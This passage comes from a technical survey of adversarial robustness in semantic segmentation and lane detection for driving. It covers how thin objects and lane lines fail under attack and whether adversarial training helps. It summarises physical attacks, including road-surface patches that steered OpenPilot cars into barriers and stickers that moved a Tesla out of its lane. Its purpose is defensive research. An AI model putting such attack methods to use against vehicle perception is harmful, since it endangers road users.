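$$\mathrm{IoU} = 1 - \frac{2k}{w}$$

so the same ragged edge costs an object half as wide twice as much.

A low IoU doesn't always mean that the object has disappeared. If the predicted pole has the right width but lies three pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 0.33, while a car shifted by the same amount keeps 0.97. A driving system could probably cope with the misplaced pole, but not with a missing one.

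Perturbations also flip the labels of thin objects more easily, because these objects lack interior pixels that the model classifies by a large margin, and the same class often lies on both sides of them. A perturbation that raises the score for "building" relative to "pole" can therefore narrow a pole from both sides.

### One column of cells

Many networks compute their class scores on a grid coarser than the image, so a pole may depend on a single column of cells. In an invented example, the cells are 8 pixels apart, and the score for "pole" is 6 higher than the score for "building" in one column but 10 lower in the columns on either side. With linear interpolation, this margin falls to zero 3 pixels from the middle of the column, so the predicted pole is 6 pixels wide. If an attack lowers the margin by 4 everywhere, the predicted pole shrinks to 2 pixels. If it lowers the margin by 6,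 the pole vanishes. At the edge of a car, where the margin for "car" might change from +10 to −10 between neighbouring cells, a drop of 4 moves the outline by less than 2 pixels.

The attacker also has fewer cells to change. On this grid, a pole 200 pixels tall takes up about 25 cells and the car about 375.

### Rare classes

Thin objects cover few pixels, so they have little influence on training. If poles make up 1% of the training pixels and the loss is a plain average over pixels, a network can label them all as "building" with little increase in the loss. Where the network is unsure, it will tend to choose the more common class.

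A network can fail on a rare class even when the objects are large and nobody attacks it. *AD-SAM* (2025) adapts a general segmentation model to street scenes. On Cityscapes, the model's IoU is 98.3% for road, 94.8% for sky, 92.6% for building and 72.5% for train. On BDD100K, another driving dataset, only 47 of the 7,000 training images contain trains. The model never predicts train in the BDD100K validation images, and its IoU for that class is zero.

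An attack can widen the accuracy gap between common and rare classes. Halmosi and colleagues also scored some of their Pascal VOC networks without the background pixels. For one PSPNet trained only on perturbed images, accuracy over all pixels fell from 79.1% on clean images to 46.2% at 8/255, a loss of less than half. On objects alone, it fell from 38.5% to 9.1%, a loss of more than three quarters. The gap was smaller for their most accurate robust network, which kept 70.6% overall and 55.5% on objects. Most Pascal VOC objects aren't thin, so these results concern how common a class is, not how thin its objects are.

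### Damage class by class

Comparing Cityscapes scores for pole, traffic sign, rider and fence with those for road, building and sky, both with and without an l-infinity attack, would help separate these causes. We know of no table that gives these scores.

The closest evidence comes from an attack in *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) that changes few pixels but may change them by any amount. The attacker sees only the label map and can query the network about 1,000 times. The attack looks for influential pixels within the region that the network predicts for each class and sets their colour values to 0 or 255. It aims to change about 5% of each region, or roughly one pixel every three rows on a pole 6 pixels wide.

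On 100 Cityscapes frames, this attack lowered DeepLabV3's mIoU from 79.8% to 10.1% by changing 3.3% of the pixels. SegFormer's fell from 80.2% to 34.1%. The researchers report that under a slightly simpler version of the attack, DeepLabV3 lost most of its IoU for traffic signs, traffic lights, people and riders within about 200 queries, much earlier than under an older attack that searches the whole frame at once.

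This shows that small classes can fail quickly, but much of the speed comes from the design of the attack. SegPAR searches every class region separately, so a traffic light gets as much attention as the road. According to Song, Go and colleagues, the older attack tends to concentrate its queries on a few large or easily disturbed regions. How soon the same network loses its traffic lights therefore depends on how the attack searches. The results don't establish that a traffic light is easier to flip than a patch of road under the same budget.

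Evidence from whole-image attacks on street scenes is mixed. On Pascal VOC, a gap between pooled and per-image scores pointed to a loss of small objects, but the Cityscapes networks of Halmosi and colleagues do not show that gap. A PSPNet trained only on perturbed images ended at 20.3% mIoU pooled and 22.7% per image. However, this comparison may be unable to detect the loss in street scenes, because one frame often contains near and distant objects of the same class, and the near ones dominate the score.

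### Attacking an edge detector

To find a pole, a network has to pick out two edges a few pixels apart. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, tested whether an attacker can disrupt edge detection itself. They attacked HED, a convolutional network that estimates the probability that each pixel lies on an edge. They used 200 photographs on which people had marked the boundaries.

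The experiment used four attacks of ten steps each. The first simply raises the loss, the second tries to suppress all edges, the third tries to create edges everywhere, and the fourth tries to invert the edge map, swapping edges and non-edges. The table gives the F-score, which combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges that the network finds.

| Budget | Raise the loss | Suppress edges | Create edges | Invert the edge map |
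|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 1/255 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.728 |
| 4/255 | 0.636 | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| 8/255 | 0.588 | 0.645 | 0.642 | 0.332 |
| 16/255 | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.580 | 0.312 |

An attacker can clearly disrupt edge detection, but the damage is slight when each pixel can change by at most one grey level. With the same limit, the ordinary PSPNet lost almost every correct label, though those attacks ran for 300 steps. The edge detector, HED, also combines edge maps from several depths of the network, and the scoring thins the detected edges to lines. Both steps hide some of the damage.

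The attack mostly failed to hide edges with strong contrast. In one example, it hid the boundary between a mountain and the sky, which takes more context to recognise, but not the high-contrast leg of a buffalo. This is consistent with the perturbation being able to reduce the contrast across an edge by at most 32 grey levels. A dark pole against a bright sky should therefore be harder to erase than a grey pole in front of a grey facade.

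*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) confirms that the edges are still in the attacked image. It trained one classifier on edge maps from HED and another on edge maps from the Canny detector, an older method that finds edges with a fixed formula. A five-step attack at 8/255 on HED and its classifier lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 0.3%. On the same attacked images, the Canny classifier still reached 54.8%, compared with 76.7% on clean images. The attack didn't target the Canny detector, so this result doesn't show that the Canny detector is safe.

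Cosgrove and Yuille also added perturbations computed on HED to the input of a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Pascal VOC. At 16/255, the edge-creating attack lowered mIoU from 82.2% to 55.3%, and the edge-suppressing attack lowered it to 68.1%. Shuffling the values of the edge-creating perturbation weakened its effect, leaving mIoU at 77.5%. False edges harmed segmentation more than weakened real ones did. This is a problem for thin structures, because a few false edges beside a pole or a kerb could hide it among similar lines.

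### Finding lane markings

Cityscapes can't be used to measure what happens to lane markings, because none of its 19 classes is a lane marking and its annotators labelled the paint as road. A network could miss every painted line and still get a perfect score for road. Some datasets label road features more finely. The network attacked in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021), for example, has separate classes for lanes and kerbs. Lane markings matter because, as Bär and colleagues note, the main use of cameras in automated vehicles is to detect them and traffic signs.

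Most of the evidence comes from lane detection, a separate task in which a network traces each lane line along the road. Methods differ in how tightly they restrict the line's shape.

Segmentation methods classify each pixel as part of a line or not, then fit curves through the line pixels. SCNN, a well-known example, passes information along the rows and columns of its feature grid, so a visible stretch of a line can help it detect a hidden one. LaneNet first separates line pixels from the background, then groups them into individual lines by comparing their features. Row-wise methods assume that a line crosses each image row at most once and select one position per row for each line. Curve-fitting methods predict the few coefficients of a polynomial. Anchor-based methods start from straight candidate lines and predict sideways corrections to them.

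A segmentation method can produce a line of any shape, including a badly distorted one. A polynomial stays smooth, but an error in one coefficient can shift or bend the whole line.

The two most common test sets are TuSimple and CULane. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes TuSimple as 6,408 clips from US highways with up to five marked lines per frame, and CULane as a large urban dataset with four. In TuSimple, a predicted point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line, and accuracy is the share of correct points. A stricter F1 score counts a line as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct. The 20-pixel tolerance is far more lenient than IoU. If a marking is 6 pixels wide, a prediction displaced by 10 pixels would have an IoU of zero, but TuSimple would count it as fully correct.

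### Shadows, triggers and patches

Lane detectors make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to add shadows, reflections, tyre marks, road repairs and traffic to street scenes. They tested seven detectors covering all the main approaches. On average, accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points and F1 by 10.5. At the highest of five severity levels, the losses were 19.1 and 33.9 points. SCNN lost the least accuracy (from 69.4% to 65.3%), but it started with the lowest accuracy, and its F1 fell by more than the average (from 49.2% to 37.7%).

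Shadows reduce accuracy the most, by 7.2 points, probably because the shadow of a railing or lamp post can look like a painted line. Reflections reduce F1 slightly more than shadows do. These disturbances are much larger than a perturbation of a few grey levels, but they are a useful baseline for what a lane detector must withstand in ordinary driving.

Attacks on lane detectors take several forms. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes tampering with the training data so that the trained network misplaces a line whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. Unlike the attacks discussed so far, this requires access to the training data. The paper tests its attacks on SCNN and three other detectors trained on CULane and TuSimple, and one attack shifts a line by 60 pixels, three times the tolerance in TuSimple. The benchmark *Safety2Drive* (2025)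 includes the fast gradient sign method and PGD in its tests of the lane detector CLRNet. Other researchers have mostly put patches on the road.

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) introduced the patch attack in *Dirty Road Can Attack*. They disguised the perturbation as a dirty repair patch, using only shades of grey. The patch exactly reproduces any lane line it covers, and the added dirt is always darker than the paint, so the markings stay as visible to a driver as before.

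Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, adapted the attack to four types of detector. They computed a patch that pushes the average position of the detected lines to the left or right, weighting the lines by their probabilities where the detector provides them. The patch was 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long and began 7 metres in front of the car. They added it digitally to 30 TuSimple clips, once for each direction, and scored only the two lines of the car's own lane.

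They then tested the same detectors on 100 one-second scenes from their own dataset, Comma2k19-LD. This time they also simulated the steering, generating new camera images as the car moved. The deviation in the table is the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane within one second.

| Detector | Approach | TuSimple accuracy, no patch (%) | TuSimple accuracy, patch (%) | Comma2k19-LD accuracy, patch (%) | Deviation, no patch (m) | Deviation, patch (m) |
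|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Segmentation | 89 | 58 | 68 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| UltraFast | Row-wise | 87 | 36 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| PolyLaneNet | Curve-fitting | 72 | 53 | 59 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| LaneATT | Anchor-based | 94 | 51 | 51 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

All four detectors lost a good deal of accuracy, and their F1 scores fell further. On TuSimple, for example, F1 fell from 75% to 28% for SCNN and from 77% to 8% for UltraFast. SCNN, the segmentation method, was not the weakest of the four, so pixel-by-pixel labelling can't be the only reason detectors lose lane lines. LaneATT, the most accurate on clean TuSimple images, did worst on Comma2k19-LD.

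### Does the car leave its lane?

A lane-centring system steers towards the midpoint between the two detected lines, so a detection error matters to the extent that it moves that midpoint. If both lines are off by more than 20 pixels but still run parallel to the road, the car may stay on course. Errors close to the car also matter more than errors far ahead, but the benchmark accuracy doesn't account for distance or for the shift in the midpoint.

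Under attack on Comma2k19-LD, PolyLaneNet had the second-lowest accuracy of the four detectors and the lowest F1 score, but it kept the car closest to the centre. In Sato and Chen's examples, its smooth curves stayed roughly parallel to the road, while SCNN's lines bent sharply. SCNN had the highest accuracy under attack, so choosing a detector by that measure would mean choosing one that let the car drift 10 centimetres further than PolyLaneNet did.

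But the disagreement is due to one detector, PolyLaneNet. Without it, accuracy ranks the other three in the same order as their deviation. Sato and Chen also found correlations of −0.55 to −0.65 between the benchmark scores and the deviation without a patch, and argue that pursuing higher scores may have made driving worse. They misread the sign, because a useful score should rise as deviation falls. Their results under attack are better evidence against the benchmark. There, accuracy correlated only weakly with deviation (−0.27 to 0.08), so a detector's accuracy on an attacked scene is a poor predictor of how far the car will drift in it.

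Sato and colleagues calculate that a car leaves its lane after drifting 0.735 metres on a US highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. All four average deviations in the table exceed the local-road threshold, and LaneATT's nearly reaches the highway threshold after one second.

In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, fooling the detector in a single frame does almost no harm, because the steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame arrives. At 72 km/h, this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The attack therefore has to fool the detector over many consecutive frames, while the car's movement changes the view. To do this, the researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict what the camera would see next and computed the patch for the whole sequence.

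The researchers targeted OpenPilot, driver-assistance software used in real cars. In 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, the patch succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds or less on average, while drivers need about 2.5 seconds to react. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. The researchers also fed a recorded attack into the controls of a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials despite automatic emergency braking. This last test shows what happens once the detector is wrong, but not how reliably a printed patch would fool it on a real road.

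These attacks did much more damage than those of Nesti and colleagues, whose posters and billboards beside the road had limited effect. The patch's position and size probably explain much of the difference. A lane detector usually receives only the part of the frame that shows the road surface, and a patch as wide as the lane fills a large share of that part.

An attacker can also add lines instead of disturbing the real ones. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a few small stickers on a road without lane lines led a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane. According to the paper, this attack is less effective than the road patch but more worrying in practice, because anyone can do it. Natural patterns can have similar effects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran OpenPilot and a driving system based on a language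 model in their simulated scenes and found that shadows, reflections and other illusions led to wrong driving decisions, some of which ended in accidents.

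## Does robust training protect the fine structure?

If outlines and poles fail because the network labels them with a small logit margin, training that widens the margins should protect them. If they fail because the network depends on faint surface patterns, training should teach it to ignore those patterns, perhaps with some loss of detail. A defence can therefore test these explanations if someone measures its effect on the fine structure. Researchers have tested Wiener filtering and training on repainted streets only against weak attacks, but they have tested adversarial training much more rigorously.

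### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ until the loss on the training images is small. Adversarial training also tries to make the loss small on the most damaging version of each image within the budget. Song and colleagues, who proposed the EroSeg attack, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + w\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\Big)$$

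where $N$ is the number of training images and $w$ sets how much the perturbed images count. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the trainer runs an attack such as PGD for a few steps, updates the weights using the perturbed images, and attacks again with the new weights.

Croce and colleagues point out that training against an attack of $k$ steps takes $k+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. Three steps quadruple the computation, and the 300 steps of a strong test would multiply it by 301. The studies below train with two to seven steps, so their networks are trained against a much weaker attack than a determined attacker would use.

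The robust training objective gives no special weight to fine structure, so rare classes such as poles have as little influence as they do in ordinary training.

### A boundary that isn't an outline

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) introduced DDC-AT, the method used to train one of the PSPNet versions discussed earlier. The method sorts the pixels of each clean training image by what Xu, Zhao and Jia call the "boundary property". A pixel has this property if attacking the image changes its predicted label. The boundary is the network's decision boundary, so a pixel in the middle of a road can have the property and a pixel on the outline of a car can lack it.

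During training, the network has two branches that predict labels from the same encoder. The main branch handles all the perturbed images, plus the clean pixels whose predicted labels stay the same under attack. The auxiliary branch handles the clean pixels whose predicted labels flip. A third branch learns to predict which pixels will flip and routes them to the auxiliary branch. As training proceeds, the share of flipping pixels falls towards zero, so the main branch handles nearly all the pixels. The finished network keeps only the main branch, so the extra branches don't slow it down.

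To test the routing, Xu and colleagues also sent other groups of flipping pixels to the auxiliary branch. The table shows mIoU on Pascal VOC without an attack and after six attack steps at about 8/255.

| Flipping pixels sent to the auxiliary branch | PSPNet, clean (%) | PSPNet, attacked (%) | DeepLabv3, clean (%) | DeepLabv3, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one branch only) | 74.3 | 27.9 | 72.7 | 28.8 |
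| From clean and perturbed images | 75.1 | 30.4 | 74.1 | 31.4 |
| From perturbed images | 74.8 | 31.8 | 74.1 | 31.2 |
| From clean images (DDC-AT) | 76.0 | 33.8 | 75.2 | 32.3 |

The gain on clean images looks reliable, because repeated DDC-AT runs varied by only about 0.1 points. Under attack, the standard deviations range from 1.2 to 4.0 points, so the differences between the three routing schemes could be due to chance. On DeepLabv3, the scheme that routes flipping pixels from both kinds of image beat DDC-AT after two and four steps.

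Xu and colleagues never sorted the pixels by their distance from an object outline, so these results don't show whether robust training protects outlines. The falling share of flipping pixels also doesn't show that the weak pixels became safe, because the training attack takes only three steps and a longer attack might still flip them. On Pascal VOC, Xu and colleagues thought that their longer tests had nearly reached the worst case, because 10 or 20 steps changed mIoU by no more than 2.5 points compared with six. Gu and colleagues then ran PGD on the released PSPNet and found an mIoU of 28.5% after 10 steps but 10.5% after 100. Stronger attacks also defeat DDC-AT on Cityscapes, even at 1/255, so the routing is better evidence about clean accuracy than about robustness.

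### Stronger attacks during training

Several groups have since tried to improve adversarial training by replacing PGD with an attack designed for segmentation. Song and colleagues trained networks on EroSeg examples, and Zhang and colleagues trained them on examples from their own attack, RP-PGD. Both groups compared this with training on PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes of DeepLabv3 models trained with seven attack steps and tested with plain PGD at about 8/255.

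| Attack used in training | EroSeg study, clean (%) | EroSeg study, 20 steps (%) | RP-PGD study, clean (%) | RP-PGD study, 20 steps (%) | RP-PGD study, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 1.5 | 73.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| PGD | 46.7 | 21.9 | 69.9 | 24.5 | 21.2 |
| SegPGD | 45.0 | 20.0 | 69.9 | 28.8 | 25.3 |
| CosPGD | 46.3 | 23.4 | 69.3 | 28.5 | 22.2 |
| RP-PGD | 50.5 | 24.6 | 69.7 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
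| EroSeg | 50.9 | 25.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Training with any of these attacks makes the network far more robust to 20-step PGD. The choice of attack matters less, and the two studies' results conflict. SegPGD training was slightly worse than PGD training in the EroSeg study but clearly better in the RP-PGD study. EroSeg training beat RP-PGD training by 0.8 points on DeepLabv3 and 0.5 on PSPNet, but Song and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether such gaps are reliable. Zhang and colleagues averaged seven runs.

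It is also uncertain how much robust training reduces clean accuracy. With RP-PGD training, the same architecture lost about 10 points of clean mIoU in one study and 4 in the other. The ordinary networks in the two studies differ by nearly 14 points before any attack, so the training or evaluation must have differed in other ways. Longer training attacks seem to reduce clean accuracy more. When Song and colleagues increased the number of EroSeg steps in training from three to seven, clean mIoU fell from 53.4% to 50.9%, while mIoU under the 20-step attack rose from 21.0% to 25.4%.

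A network's score after 20 steps of PGD is only an upper bound on its robustness, and more steps can lower it much further. When Gu and colleagues attacked a Cityscapes PSPNet trained on 3-step PGD examples, its mIoU was 28.8% after 10 steps, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. The EroSeg tests may have been weaker still. The EroSeg paper lists 0.001, apparently as the step size. If its PGD tests also used that value and started from the clean image, 20 steps could change a pixel value by at most 5 grey levels, out of a budget of 8.

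Training with seven attack steps gives more durable results. Gu and colleagues' PSPNet, trained on 7-step PGD examples, fell only from 26.0% after 10 attack steps to 22.8% after 100. The network may really be resistant, or plain PGD may be stalling because much of each step goes toward pixels that are already misclassified. Halmosi and colleagues used ten attacks to reduce the scores of every Cityscapes network trained on half clean images to almost nothing. They concluded that the share of perturbed images in training matters most, but their half-clean networks were apparently trained with only three attack steps. The RP-PGD and EroSeg networks, trained with seven, still need to be tested against a similar set of attacks.

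Song and colleagues designed EroSeg around the idea that boundaries and small objects are the weak points, so it should be a good test of that idea. If they are right, training on it should help those pixels most, but they report only mIoU, which doesn't show whether it does. Their object weighting is also hard to interpret on Cityscapes, which has no background class. The formula gives class 0 a weight of 0.3 and all other classes 0.7, and class 0 in the usual Cityscapes numbering is road.

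### Starting from a robust classifier

Most segmentation networks begin with an encoder pretrained to classify everyday photographs. Croce and colleagues suspected that this pretraining was part of the problem, because ordinary classifiers fail under very small perturbations. Their method, PIR-AT, starts instead from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. The decoder starts from random weights, and the whole network then trains on PGD examples at 4/255.

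The table shows results for one architecture (UPerNet with a small ConvNeXt encoder) on Pascal VOC. The cost column multiplies the number of passes through the data by $k+1$, so ordinary training ($k=0$) for 50 passes would have a value of 50. It leaves out the compute needed to train the classifier, since robust classifiers are freely available.

| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Cost | Clean mIoU (%) | Accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
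|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 150 | 77.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 150 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 900 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 73.1 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Robust | 5 | 300 | 75.2 | 88.6 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 88.6 | 71.5 |

With two attack steps and a short training run, starting from a robust classifier gives the model a good deal of protection, compared with almost none from an ordinary start. Six times as much training from an ordinary start gives about the same protection as the short robust run, so the robust classifier mainly saves time. These scores come from SEA, the three-attack test described earlier, and are much more trustworthy than scores after 20 steps of PGD.

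The loss of clean accuracy is small here, even though every training image is perturbed. A PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on perturbed Pascal VOC images had a clean mIoU of 24.3%. A PSPNet with the same size encoder that Croce and colleagues trained with PIR-AT reached 68.9%. Croce and colleagues also used a robust start, a smaller training budget, more attack steps and differently cropped evaluation images, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. But the comparison shows that a network can train only on perturbed images without losing most of its clean accuracy.

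Croce and colleagues also tried their own attack losses in training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They say this is expected for the Jensen-Shannon loss. That loss ignores pixels the model already gets confidently wrong, which helps an attack, but training needs to correct those pixels.

The results are less encouraging for fine structure. In tests by Halmosi and colleagues, the Pascal VOC networks that favoured large objects were PIR-AT networks. Their pooled mIoU under attack was about 33%, compared with about 6% for the networks the researchers had trained only on perturbed images, but the per-image averages were nearly the same. PIR-AT's robust initialization therefore seems to have protected mainly large objects.

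The per-image average also has a weakness, because scattered false labels could lower it as much as lost objects do. If the network labels even a few pixels as "sheep" in a picture without sheep, the IoU for that class is zero, and the formula includes this zero in the average. Separating the two effects would require counting how many small objects remain in the predictions.

PIR-AT's published results cover Pascal VOC and ADE20K. Whether it would preserve poles and distant pedestrians in Cityscapes is an open question.

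### Learning depth as well

Earlier, in 2020, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt used only unperturbed images to train a network to estimate both the class of each part of the scene and its distance. Distance usually changes abruptly at an object's outline, so learning to estimate it might give the encoder an additional training signal for outlines, one that doesn't depend on surface texture.

Xu and colleagues compared DDC-AT with a multi-task method that is almost certainly this one. Under a two-step attack on Cityscapes, the multi-task PSPNet scored an mIoU of 38.4%, compared with 26.2% for an ordinary network and 50.2% for DDC-AT. According to Gu and colleagues, a strong attack can fool the depth-trained network completely. The early gain is therefore weak evidence that training on depth protects outlines.

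### Do robust networks blur outlines on clean images?

There is reason to expect some blurring, because adversarial training can give the same image conflicting labels. If a grey pole differs by $c$ grey levels from a perfectly regular grey facade behind it, an attacker with a budget of $\epsilon\ge c$ can erase the pole or paint an identical one on a bare facade. The same picture then appears in training sometimes labelled "pole" and sometimes "building". The network can't fit both labels, and bare facades are more common, so it will tend to predict "building" even for poles in clean images.

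If $c$ lies between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, the clean pictures with and without the pole remain distinguishable, but the attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them, so no network can be right under every perturbation. For a pole with a contrast of 6 levels, clean accuracy suffers at a budget of 8/255, but only robustness suffers at 4/255. This may be one reason why Croce and colleagues, who trained at the smaller budget, lost so little clean accuracy. Real facades vary, and most objects differ from their surroundings by more than 8 levels somewhere, so the argument explains the loss of faint detail but not of whole classes.

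The main results of these studies for robust Cityscapes networks include mIoU but not boundary scores or IoU by class. Halmosi and colleagues also report pixel accuracy and the per-image average. These figures allow some inferences about clean images.

An ordinary PSPNet has a clean accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 83.3% for one that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on SegPGD examples. The additional wrong pixels, about 10% of the image, could all fit in the band around object boundaries, which Anani and colleagues measured at about 15% of a Cityscapes frame. Accuracy alone therefore can't rule out that the whole loss is at outlines.

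The pooled mIoU falls by about half, which is probably more than a loss of detail alone would explain. The per-image average falls less, from 52.6% to 32.4%. A class that appears in few frames, such as train, counts as much as road in the pooled score but probably little in the per-image one. Poles appear in almost every street scene, so segmenting them worse would lower both scores. The larger fall in the pooled score therefore suggests that the network lost more accuracy on rare classes than on thin objects.

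The EroSeg results are even harder to interpret. The clean mIoU of DeepLabv3 fell by 9 points with 7-step training. Every class could have lost 9 points through slightly blurred outlines, or three classes with an IoU of 58% could have disappeared while the other sixteen stayed the same. A table of IoU by class would distinguish these cases, and Boundary IoU on clean images would measure the blurring directly. Neither requires an attack, and Croce and colleagues have released their robust networks, so anyone could run both checks on Pascal VOC and ADE20K.

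### Training a network to repair masks

Adversarial perturbations can also help restore fine structure. In *Learning from Adversity*, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained a mask refiner called Phoenix, which takes an image and a rough mask of an object and returns a better mask. A refiner learns from pairs of bad and good masks. Earlier refiners mostly got their bad masks by randomly growing, shrinking or roughening the correct mask, regardless of the image's content.

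Kim and Hwang instead attack the Segment Anything Model, a general model that outlines whatever object a user indicates. They leave the image unchanged and add a few adjustable vectors to the input of the model's decoder. They then adjust these vectors with steps of the fast gradient sign method to make the mask expand, contract or invert. The attack is meant to stop when the mask's overlap with the correct mask (IoU) falls to a target drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.9. The refiner then learns to correct the altered masks.

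Kim and Hwang measured how strongly the location of the resulting errors correlated with maps of edges and texture in each image. The correlations ranged from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the errors lay mostly along edges and textures in some images and mostly in uniform regions in others. This fits poorly with the claim that adversarial damage is always damage to edges and textures, though an attack on a decoder's input may behave differently from one on pixels.

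A correlation near zero doesn't mean that the errors are far from object boundaries. The correlations also clustered around zero for the masks that earlier methods had grown or shrunk, even though those changes occur along the object's outline. Perhaps the errors fall just beside the edge, or the many other edges in the image weaken the correlation.

Mask refiners performed better when trained on adversarial errors than on random ones. Kim and Hwang tested this on images with many thin and intricate objects, starting from rough U-Net masks with an average IoU of 54.7%. Phoenix raised the IoU to 67.8% after training on randomly altered masks and to 75.7% after training on adversarial ones. An older refiner, SegRefiner, improved from 58.7% to 71.8% with the same change in training masks. Training on adversarial errors also worked better than training on the real mistakes of two segmentation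 networks, which Kim and Hwang attribute to the adversarial errors' greater variety and adjustable severity.

The gains were largest at boundaries. On everyday photographs, refining the masks from Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that outlines individual objects, raised average precision from 39.8% to 46.9%. Average precision measured only near outlines rose more, from 27.3% to 38.8%. The images evidently still contained much of the detail that Mask R-CNN had missed.

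However, Kim and Hwang designed Phoenix to correct ordinary segmentation errors and tested it only on clean images. On an attacked street scene, a refiner would receive the perturbed image along with the damaged mask, and an attacker who knew about the refiner could account for it when computing the perturbation.
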